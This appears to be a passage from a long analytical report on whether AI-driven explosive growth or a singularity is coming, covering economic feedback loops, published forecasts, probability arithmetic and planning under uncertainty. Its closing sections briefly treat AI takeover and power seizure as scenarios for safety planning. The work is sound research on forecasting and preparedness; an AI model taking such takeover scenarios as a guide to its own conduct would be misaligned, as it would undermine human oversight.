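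National figures offer some support for a larger effect. Fortune (2026) reported the argument that US productivity began to revive in 2025. Supporters think companies have passed the low point of a "J-curve". Firms first spend time and money reorganising around a major new technology, which lowers measured productivity, and benefit later. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter while employment in the sector fell, and concluded that AI was contributing a great deal to productivity growth.

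The timing fits, but the case isn't strong yet. Productivity often jumps for a year or two as the economy moves through booms and recessions. Brown himself thought the earlier job cuts in these industries were probably a correction after too much hiring during the pandemic. The technology sector also sells the equipment and services for the AI boom, so its output would rise even if its customers had not yet gained anything. Faster productivity growth in shops, hospitals and building firms would be much more persuasive evidence.

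The effect on jobs is similarly uneven. In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced a revised version of the study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which found no widespread displacement of workers, but the employment gap it links to AI had widened to 19% for young workers. Companies may be using AI to avoid hiring beginners before they use it to reorganise their work. That would be an early sign of adoption, but still far from an economy that runs without people.

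Official statistics may also miss some of the benefit. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. Cunningham and colleagues infer from the answers that users gain far more than AI companies earn. Output figures leave out most of this gain when the service is free or cheap. But this gain can't fund new chips or laboratories, so it adds little to the feedback that a singularity requires.

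### How weak loops can add up

The strongest argument for explosive growth relies on several feedback loops combined, none of which has to be strong enough by itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software makes chip designers more productive, and better chips run more AI researchers. Both raise output, and some of that output pays for more chips and more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

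A column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, explains that growth explodes if each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Using historical estimates of how quickly research gets harder, Davidson and colleagues calculate that AI would have to take over only 13% of the tasks in every sector for this to happen. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate, so the last few percentage points have the greatest effect. Automating tasks in hardware research is especially valuable because returns there have diminished more slowly than elsewhere. Automating one of these tasks does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods and services.

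In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of tasks in the rest of the economy, and output reaches infinity within six years. If the feedback loops are only just strong enough to produce this result, the same process could take many decades.

These thresholds are low because the basic model assumes that a large enough supply of one task can always make up for a shortage of another. If AI provided unlimited amounts of work that makes up 20% of the economy's costs, output in that model would have no ceiling. But if every product needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, making that 20% free would raise output by at most 25% (1/0.8 = 1.25). Spread over ten years, that is about 2.3% of extra growth a year. Many rich countries would have their best decade in living memory, but growth would be far short of a singularity.

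Reality lies somewhere between the two cases, and history suggests that the limits matter. Machines have taken over far more than 13% of the tasks that Americans did in 1820, yet output per person has grown by an average of only 1.7% a year since. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter and would make AI-driven growth trail off if automation stopped, but argue that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. Earlier machines took generations to move from one kind of work to the next, and they did little research, so the past doesn't refute this. But the low thresholds apply to an economy without bottlenecks, and the more realistic case depends on a speed of automation nobody has yet observed.

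The model by Cunningham and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the wider economy would have to contribute. They put the loop inside AI research at about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to add 0.4. If compute receives two-thirds of research spending, and ignoring any gains from extra data, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise output by about 3.7%. If models gain about twelve points a year, roughly the recent pace, AI would have to add more than 50% to world output every year, which is far more than it adds now.

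The answer changes if "output" means the budget of one AI company. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which is nearly 10% for each point. If better models caused most of that growth, the loop through a company's own revenue may already be strong enough to make up the difference. But it can't stay that strong for long unless the wider economy grows too. A company with revenue of $50 billion that tripled every year would earn more than today's world output within about eight years. Economic loops could therefore sustain several years of accelerating AI progress before it became clear whether the rest of the economy would speed up too.

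### Could AI speed up its own spread?

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people set the pace of adoption. A capable AI agent might not have to wait for them, because it can use the same software as a human employee, write the code that connects old systems, and train the staff. An electric motor, by contrast, could not redesign the factory that used it. New companies could also start with AI in most roles and take customers from firms that are slow to change, much as online shops did.

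Sales are the best evidence for fast adoption, since customers must think a product is worth paying for. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Most of the acceleration came from Anthropic, and Todd asked whether it would last. Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 shows that its revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. At the slower rate, revenue would still grow nearly fivefold in a year, so demand is still growing extremely fast, but it has stopped accelerating for now. Some of that demand comes from technology companies using AI to build more AI products.

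The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Davidson and colleagues, but Todd estimates that this stock could run the equivalent of only about 100 million human workers with GPT-5's abilities. If AI became good enough for most office jobs, computing power could be scarce for years. AI can help to design chips, but Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Until AI shortens those cycles too, hardware will respond much more slowly than software.

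Robots could eventually remove that limit. If robots, machine tools and mines could together build a complete copy of themselves in a year without human labour, physical output could double every year until land, energy or materials ran short. Nobody has built such a system. The robots would also have to handle repairs, accidents and odd materials, and a program can't easily check that kind of work, so broad capabilities matter to the physical loop as well.

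Getting permission to build may be the tightest constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. AI can fill in planning applications quickly, but it can't make local residents support a project. But a country that allowed rapid building could gain a large advantage, which would put pressure on others to follow.

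*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections of this sort, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. The condition is crucial, and three years later AI has still improved most at tasks whose results computers can check. The doubts about regulation and physical bottlenecks also remain.

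### What to watch over the next few years

We can tell which account is doing better without waiting for world output to grow by 30% a year, because the two sides expect different things well before that.

| What to measure | Evidence for a broad transformation | Evidence for slow or narrow change |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity outside technology | Growth well above its historical rate for several years, including in health care, retail and construction | Gains that stay within software and related industries, or fade after a year or two |
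| Company surveys | Most executives report measured gains, and the size of the gains grows with each generation of AI | Most still report no effect, even though their staff use AI every day |
| Work without an automatic score | Models improve at it as fast as at coding and mathematics | The gap keeps widening |
| Time from a new model to routine use | It shrinks from years to months, even in large, regulated organisations | It barely changes as models improve |
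| Chip factories and robots | Construction times fall, and labour's share of costs drops towards zero along the whole supply chain | AI designs better products, but people take as long as before to build them |
| Real interest rates | A large, lasting rise that government debt and inflation don't explain | Rates stay within their usual range |

Some of these measures are easy to misread during an investment boom. Building data centres adds to national output even if they are never put to good use, and heavy borrowing to pay for them can raise interest rates. One check is to compare companies in the same industry that adopted AI agents at different times. If early adopters pull ahead and later ones see similar gains after a shorter delay, AI is probably speeding up its own spread. If later adopters take just as long to see gains, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about what sets the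 pace.

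## How likely is a singularity, and how should one arrive at a number?

Published forecasts range from 8% to 80% for events that people associate with a singularity. Much of this spread exists because forecasters answered different questions. Some considered only whether AI will automate AI research, while others assumed that it already had. Hardly anyone has estimated the probability of a singularity itself.

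### Different questions, different numbers

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a forecast for AI that builds its own successor. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) argues that AI can already do most of the engineering in AI research, and that the field advances mainly through engineering. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated their forecast on November 10, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

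The largest sample comes from a standing panel of several hundred AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. METR (2025) and the same institute ran a pilot study of just 8 experts and 10 superforecasters.

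| Forecast | Event | Conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | A leading model can train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 | None | About 60% (30% by the end of 2027) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% |
| METR, August 2025 | AI progress is three times as fast as in 2018–2024 for two years, all before 2029 | None | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |
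| Forethought, August 2025 | Software progress keeps accelerating after an initial jump | AI has fully automated AI research; the stock of chips is fixed; nobody pauses the work | About 60% |
| Forethought, August 2025 | More than ten years of AI progress happen within one year | The same | About 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Before 2100, most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | None | Experts and superforecasters 80% |
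| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | By 2040, AI's impact is comparable to the rise of humans | None | Experts 11%, superforecasters 8.5% |

Clark's 60% covers only the automation assumption. His forecast could come true even if the model trained its successor no faster than people would, and the successor didn't speed up the next round. Davidson and Houlden's 60%, in the Forethought paper, is the chance of further acceleration once automation has happened. Someone who accepted both figures, and treated the two kinds of automation as the same, would put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 followed by further acceleration at 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The chance of automation followed by ten years of progress in one year would be 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. Neither result accounts for whether the gains spread beyond AI.

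The last forecast in the table comes closest to a singularity, but it concerns the size of AI's impact, not its speed. The experts gave a further 24% to an impact like that of agriculture and 35% to one like that of electricity.

In METR's pilot, experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on the chance of a threefold acceleration if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, with medians of 20.5% and 18%. They disagreed sharply about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap, so the dispute was mostly about how far the effects of acceleration would extend. However, the pilot had only 18 participants, and a few different recruits could have changed the medians a great deal.

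Forecasts disagree even when the questions are similar. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If AGI arrives this century, the experts give a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Since they give an 80% chance that it arrives this century, their overall chances are roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that an even more capable AI arrives before 2028. The experts answered before METR's assessment came out, and Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, but neither difference explains a gap this wide.

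Interviews can explain why people disagree, even if they don't produce a number. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, held in August and September 2025. It defines an intelligence explosion as AI that develops better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way, but 16 mentioned technical obstacles to explosive growth. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. A researcher can think an explosion is possible, see obstacles to it and still worry about automation, so we can infer little about how likely researchers think an explosion is from the fact that most think it is possible.

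### Multiplying along the chain

One way to estimate the probability of a singularity is to give each of the five assumptions a probability and multiply them. Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier assumptions being true. The numbers below, for a singularity by 2040, only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Assumption | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Probability that all hold so far |
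|---|---|---|
| Automation | 80% | 80% |
| Returns | 50% | 40% |
| No bottleneck | 50% | 20% |
| Duration | 60% | 12% |
| Reach | 50% | 6% |

This method makes people say which step they doubt. It also shows why someone can give every step at least a 50% chance and still consider a singularity improbable.

The most common mistake is to judge each link separately and forget that they tend to hold or fail together. Suppose AI is equally likely to be good at solving new kinds of problem or not. If it is, each link holds with a probability of 90%, and if it isn't, 30%. The chance that all five links hold is then the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, which is 30%. Someone who judged each link separately would give each a 60% chance and multiply the five to get only 8%. That figure is too low because success at the first link is evidence that AI is good at new problems, which raises the second link's probability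 from 60% to 75% and the later ones further.

A chain of probabilities also gives too low an estimate if it leaves out a route to a singularity. The 6% above might cover only a software-driven explosion. If the slower loops through chip design and factories had a 10% chance of producing a singularity where software alone failed, the total would be 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.10, or about 15%. Leaving out an obstacle makes the estimate too high. A 20% chance that governments stop the process would reduce 15% to 12%. Lifland and colleagues assume no slowdown, so anyone forecasting what will actually happen has to add that chance back.

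The number of steps also matters. Five steps at 80% each give 33%, but ten steps at 80% give 11%. A sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into more steps, unless the probability of each step rises as the steps get smaller.

### Starting from a base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of similar cases, which forecasters call a reference class. Using one helps protect forecasters from being swayed by a good story. For a singularity, however, the estimate depends largely on which reference class they choose.

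Hanson's history of growth includes two jumps comparable to a singularity, the arrival of farming and the arrival of industry. The table gives estimates, based on those two jumps, of the probability of another within 25 years. The estimates use three ways of counting the opportunities for a jump.

| What counts as an opportunity | Record | Chance of a jump in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each year since the start of Hanson's data | 2 jumps in 2 million years | 0.0025% |
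| Each year since farming began | 2 jumps in about 10,000 years | 0.5% |
| Each doubling of world output | 2 jumps in roughly 25 doublings | About 10% |

The highest estimate is 4,000 times the lowest, though all three use the same two events. Counting by doublings makes more sense if growth creates the conditions for faster growth, as in Roodman's model, while counting by years is better if the jumps were accidents. Which of these is true is part of what people disagree about when they argue over a singularity, so the base rate can't settle the argument.

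Major technologies are another possible reference class. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for cases with few data, estimates the chance of success next time as (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). If none of twenty major technologies transformed society within a few years, the chance for the next is 1/22, or about 5%. If the list has only five, the chance is 1/7, or about 14%, so the estimate depends on how many technologies one lists, even if the facts about AI are the same. Applying the rule to AI also assumes that it is comparable to inventions like the steam engine, whereas supporters of a singularity argue that AI differs because it can do research. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence similarly assumes a class in which sustained acceleration is very rare.

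Trying several reference classes and seeing how far apart the answers are is therefore better. Reference classes also work better for single links than for the whole chain. For example, the history of electricity helps us estimate how fast organisations adopt a technology, but not whether AI can choose good experiments.

### Updating on evidence

Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which new evidence should change any starting estimate. Suppose someone starts at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7. They then observe something twice as likely if a singularity is coming as if it isn't. The odds double to 6 to 7, and the probability becomes 6/13, or 46%. If the observation were only 1.1 times as likely, the probability would rise to 32%. If it were ten times as likely, the probability would rise to 81%.

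An impressive new model may therefore be weak evidence of a coming singularity. One would expect rapid progress in coding before a singularity, but also during steady progress at today's pace. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely that progress is under one scenario than under the others.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is more informative, but it mostly helps show which scenarios to discard. The starting probabilities and likelihoods in this example are again only illustrative.

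| Scenario | Starting probability | Chance of seeing a doubled pace | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity | 30% | 60% | 42% |
| Temporary or narrow acceleration | 40% | 50% | 47% |
| Steady progress | 20% | 20% | 9% |
| Slowdown | 10% | 10% | 2% |

The finding raises the probability of a singularity by lowering the probabilities of steady progress and of a slowdown. It does little to distinguish a singularity from an acceleration that fades or stays narrow.

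Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. Two independent observations, each twice as likely if a singularity is coming as if it isn't, would raise a 30% estimate to 63%. If the second is only another report of the first, the estimate should rise to just 46%. Mowshowitz lists several prominent people who revised their views after METR's report, including Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Lifland and colleagues call the report their biggest single source. These views are therefore not separate confirmations of METR's estimate.

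A very surprising observation raises a further problem. Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. After METR's report, they kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up. In those futures, the median date was February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, by which they mean AI that a company would rather have alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. When they also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2-fold, the median moved later.

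This filtering treats 1.7 as correct. But when a model gives an observation such a low probability, either could be wrong, and METR itself would not have been surprised by a much smaller acceleration. The group's simpler extrapolations are less extreme and mostly point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several still depend on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

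### Who has been right so far?

People who put a date on the singularity have a poor record. The dates from Good, von Foerster and the young Yudkowsky have all passed, though Vinge's window runs until 2030. These failures are a good reason to distrust precise dates, but only a modest reason to lower the overall probability. If someone spreads a 30% chance evenly over the next fifty years, ten years without a singularity should lower it only to about 26%.

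Recent forecasts by the AI Futures Project have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a takeoff in 2027, which they considered the most likely year. Their median dates were later because takeoff could come long after 2027 but not long before it. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's own median then moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026. By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved his date for automated coding more than a year earlier, to mid-2028, and in November the group decided that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Good forecasters change their minds, but revisions this large show that no single date deserves much confidence.

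The scenario made many predictions specific enough to grade. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as predicted. By August, the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70–90%. The group acknowledged some clear misses. For example, the scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently had not happened. The speed-up of AI research, the measure that matters most for a singularity, was also well behind schedule, but it is now five months ahead if METR's estimate is right. The group graded its own work, but it deserves credit for making predictions that could fail.

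Sceptics and cautious forecasters have lately made the opposite mistake of underestimating progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the last 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters and the public were furthest behind. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI appears to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Even in 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who expected such rapid progress, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus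 called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Programming forecasts were no better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in late 2025, the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a set of hard coding problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. It solved only five of the fifteen problems, so luck may have helped, but the same experts had also underestimated progress on other benchmarks.

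Todd found that leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen within six months, it usually took six to eighteen. But some of their forecasts are hard to grade. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the prediction more precisely before anyone could test it. The essay judged it unlikely to come true.

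Most forecasters did correctly expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The record therefore supports raising estimates for automation, at least in coding and mathematics, but not for reach.

### Interests and selection

Clark argues from public evidence and says he reached his conclusion reluctantly. He also co-founded Anthropic, which benefits if investors believe AI is about to improve itself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was announcing "early signs" of such self-improvement that same week. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause, and an alarming forecast makes that case more urgent. Both interests are reasons to rely more on evidence that outsiders can check than on the forecasters' confidence, though neither shows that the forecasts are wrong.

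University researchers have incentives as well. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, one academic said that those who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a researcher at an AI company said that people in academia feared losing funding. Staff at AI companies said their leaders encouraged such discussions. These staff also see unreleased models, which gives them information that academics lack. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to take those jobs, which partly explains why the staff agree.

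The choice of participants also affects the studies' results. Only one in seven of the researchers whom Field and colleagues invited took part, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations. METR chose its experts partly for their experience in forecasting AI, so they don't represent AI researchers in general. Superforecasters earned the title mainly on geopolitical questions, where expecting little change is often right. That habit may make their AI forecasts less accurate if progress is accelerating and more accurate if it is about to slow.

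Many of the best-known forecasters also read and advise one another. In August, Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research when he estimated how quickly AI's help with coding was growing. That is sensible, but three similar estimates from such a group may contain little more information than one. A forecast from someone with different data, or from a critic who has changed sides, should count for more than another from the same group.

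### How wide is an honest range?

For a singularity by 2040, a range of about 5% to 50% is easier to defend than any single number. An 80% chance of automation and even odds on each of the other four links multiply to 5%, if the odds for each link are conditional on the earlier ones. A much lower estimate requires strong evidence that some link will fail, and the studies of returns and compute bottlenecks are too inconclusive for that. An estimate above 50% requires the five conditional probabilities to average more than 87%, unless other routes make up the difference. That is hard to justify while the most detailed public estimate of the feedback is 0.6 and the effect on the wider economy is still small.

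In their analysis of the institute's panel, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in forecasts. The other half was uncertainty within each expert's own answers, which a single number does not show.

A decision does not always require a more precise estimate. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $100 million loss in a singularity, it is worth taking at any probability above 1%, so someone who estimates 5% and someone who estimates 50% should both take it. If it costs $20 million, the threshold is 20%, so the two would choose differently and a more precise estimate becomes worth pursuing. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, took a similar position. The workshop participants disagreed about how likely rapid automation was, but the report still treated it as a potential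 source of major strategic surprise.

The range also has to cover dates. A commenter on the online essay *Enough about AI timelines* complained that people plan too much around a median year for AGI. A median of 2035 could mean that nearly all the probability lies between 2033 and 2037, or that AGI has a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2028 and a one-in-five chance of not arriving before 2070. Someone who prepared only for 2035 would do reasonably well in the first case but could be badly wrong in the second.

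## How should one choose when the scenarios call for different plans?

Someone who puts the chance of a singularity by 2040 anywhere between 5% and 50% has to prepare for very different futures. Many precautions make sense in all of them, but people, money and political attention are limited, and some plans conflict.

A researcher who expects AI to transform the world within two years should work on protections that today's methods can provide. If they expect it to take longer, they might do more good by training students or founding an institute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives the example of helping a candidate win a junior office. This can be worthwhile if the candidate later rises to a more powerful office, but not if AI transforms the world first.

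The question of who should control AI raises a harder conflict. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that some people want to merge the most advanced AI development into a single project, because competition tempts developers to cut corners on safety. But whoever ran that project could gain enormous power. Chan and colleagues explain that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while none of them can vastly outthink the others. Spreading access to AI would help to preserve those checks, but it would also give more people dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons. Faster progress strengthens the case for a single project because it makes a race more dangerous, but it also strengthens the case against one because it would make the project more powerful.

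Donors have to decide whether to spend now or save. Forethought reports that the effective altruism movement, which pays for much of the work on AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow by a factor of 2.4 to 7.5 over nine years. But money saved until a singularity begins can't pay for preparations that should have started years earlier.

Governments face a similar choice about work. Suppose a retraining course costs $40,000 and raises a worker's pay by $10,000 a year. It pays for itself if the new job lasts four years, but loses money if AI takes over the job after three. If paid work is about to become scarce, planning how people will live without wages is more useful. Thorstad discusses one such plan, the windfall clause, which would bind technology companies to share profits above a certain level. He thinks it would deserve a huge effort if a singularity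 were coming, and would be less urgent otherwise. The clause costs companies nothing unless they make those profits, so a government could agree it with them now and still retrain people. But it could not spend the same money on both retraining and a basic income.

### Planning for a range of dates

Ord argues against planning only for the most likely scenario in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), which is about when AI will have transformative effects, a less demanding event than a singularity. One of his examples is Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will match top experts at virtually all mental work. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that this would happen during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. On these figures, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

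Ord also warns against treating uncertainty as permission to believe whatever is convenient. If experts tell a mayor that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor can't ignore the risk just because an eruption is unlikely.

His own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He uses it to decide whether slow projects are worthwhile. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives sooner. That risk cuts the book's expected value by about 20%, so the book is the better choice only if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good as a quick project. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for the risk of being too late.

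That conclusion depends heavily on the forecast. Someone who gave transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving within five years would need the book to do 2.5 times as much good. Ord's method is sound at either figure, but people who expect AI to change the world very soon should reject slow projects more often than he does.

Slow projects also have to work in a world different from today's. Ord suggests that by 2035 today's leading AI companies may have collapsed and China may be ahead in making chips. Plans for a late arrival should therefore depend less on who is in charge now.

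### A worked example

In the table below, the singularity plan puts most resources into urgent protection, and the gradual plan relies on change being slow enough to handle as it comes. The hedge includes the most useful protections and otherwise follows the gradual plan. The losses are invented, and a higher number means more harm.

| Plan | Loss if a singularity comes | Loss if none comes | Largest regret |
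|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity plan | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| Gradual plan | 100 | 5 | 60 |
| Hedge | 52 | 8 | 12 |

The usual way to choose is by expected loss, which is the average of a plan's two losses, weighted by how likely each is. If the chance of a singularity is *p*, the expected losses are:

- singularity plan: 40p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 20p
- gradual plan: 100p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 95p
- hedge: 52p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 44p

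The hedge has the lowest expected loss whenever *p* is between about 6% and 50%. That covers nearly all of the range from 5% to 50%, so two people's estimates of the probability could differ widely within that range and they would still choose the same plan. Even at 5%, the hedge's expected loss is less than half a point higher than the gradual plan's.

Without the hedge, the other two plans would be equally good if the chance of a singularity were 20%. People who thought the chance was 15% would choose the gradual plan, and people who thought it was 25% would choose the singularity plan. They might argue for years about a difference that no evidence could settle, when it would be more useful to look for a third plan.

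A perfect forecast would let planners choose the best plan every time. With a 20% chance of a singularity, their expected loss would be 12, compared with 16.8 for the hedge. Perfect foresight would therefore reduce the expected loss by only 4.8 points, and a slightly better forecast would reduce it by much less.

Another method doesn't require probabilities. Regret is the difference between a plan's loss and the loss from the best plan for the future that occurs. If a singularity comes, the gradual plan loses 100 when planners could have lost only 40, so its regret is 60. If none comes, the singularity plan loses 20 instead of 5, so its regret is 15. The hedge has a regret of 12 if a singularity comes and 3 if none does. A planner who wants to minimize the worst-case regret would choose the hedge.

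Minimizing the largest regret is useful when nobody trusts the probabilities, but it would favor the hedge even if the chance of a singularity were one in a million. Adding a bad option that everyone rejects can also change which of the other plans it favors. Suppose someone proposes shutting down all AI research, with a loss of 30 if a singularity would otherwise have come and 90 if not. Its largest regret would be 85, so this method would rule it out. But it lowers the best possible loss in the singularity scenario from 40 to 30, which raises the hedge's largest regret to 22. The singularity plan's largest regret is still 15, so it now looks best. Rejected options don't affect a comparison of expected losses, so that is the better method when people can agree on even a rough range of probabilities.

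The table also treats all futures without a singularity alike, although a temporary acceleration could cause some of the same harm as a singularity. If each plan's loss under a temporary acceleration were halfway between its two losses in the table, a 40% chance of a temporary acceleration would count as much as a 20% chance of a singularity. Someone who also gave a singularity a 10% chance should then plan as if that chance were 30%.

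### When a better estimate is worth having

The hedge does well because partial protection gives most of the benefit of full protection. The next table shows the results if partial protection doesn't give most of that benefit. Only the hedge's loss in a singularity changes.

| Hedge's loss if a singularity comes | Probabilities at which the hedge is best | Hedge's largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 6% to 50% | 12 |
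| 70 | 9% to 29% | 30 |
| 90 | None | 50 |

At 70, someone who believes the chance is 15% should choose the hedge, and someone who believes it is 40% should choose the singularity plan. At 90, the hedge is never best, and the choice again depends on whether the probability is above or below 20%. Better forecasts would be valuable in both cases, as would research into whether partial protection works, which may be easier to test than whether a singularity is coming.

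Half-measures may fail in the conflict over control of AI. Two merged national projects might race each other as recklessly as many companies would, while each held nearly as much power as a single project. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a different compromise, in which rivals agree beforehand to share the benefits whoever wins. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of getting everything, but it would be difficult to make the winner keep its promise to share.

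### Testing a plan against many futures

Real decisions involve many uncertain quantities. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, in which analysts start with a plan instead of a prediction. They use a computer model to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for what the failures have in common, then change the plan and test it again.

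A water agency in Southern California used the method to test its 25-year plan. Analysts ran the plan through 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, costs and the agency's own performance. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them, meaning that total costs were at least 20% higher than the agency's best estimate. These failures came from a combination of less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. When the analysts kept the same early steps but had the agency check supply and demand every five years and respond to any large gap between them, the number of failures fell to about 30. The agency chose a version with extra recycling and water storage, which failed in 25.

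In a second case, the answer depended on one assumption. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to keep insuring property against terrorism. Two government bodies had concluded that the scheme would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues found that almost any other assumption about those payments reversed the conclusion.

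We can apply the same method to the plans above by combining six probabilities of a singularity (5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%) with the three possible losses for the hedge, which gives 18 cases. The hedge comes within five points of the best plan in 14 cases, compared with 11 for the singularity plan and 8 for the gradual plan. The four cases where the hedge falls short all combine a probability of at least 30% with half-measures that work worse than in the first table. That combination is therefore the main risk for planners who choose the hedge.

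These counts are not probabilities, because the analyst chooses which cases to include. The method also needs a reasonable model. Hydrologists know roughly how rain becomes groundwater, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how AI research becomes better AI. The agency's best improvement, a check every five years, suits droughts that develop slowly, but an intelligence explosion could be over in less than five years. Robust decision making is therefore more useful here for finding the assumptions a plan depends on than for scheduling its revisions.

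### Where effort makes the most difference

The losses in these tables are for society as a whole. One person or charity can change them only slightly, so it should ask in which scenario its contribution would change them most. Forethought uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy if a given scenario happens. The value of preparing for a scenario is its probability multiplied by the leverage in it.

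People often argue that work makes the most difference if AI arrives soon, because few others are prepared for that. Forethought agrees that this lack of preparation matters, but points out that a later arrival gives people time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. It compares futures in which AI fully automates its own research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

For work to prevent an AI takeover, the comparison also depends on how good the future would be if the work succeeded. One researcher guessed that a future without a takeover would be about 30% better if automation came in 2035 instead of 2027, and another guessed about 50%. Later automation leaves more time to prevent a small group from seizing power, though it may also give authoritarian governments more influence. If these guesses are right, preventing a takeover in the 2027 scenario is worth the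 extra effort only if one can reduce the risk by 30–50% more than in the 2035 scenario.

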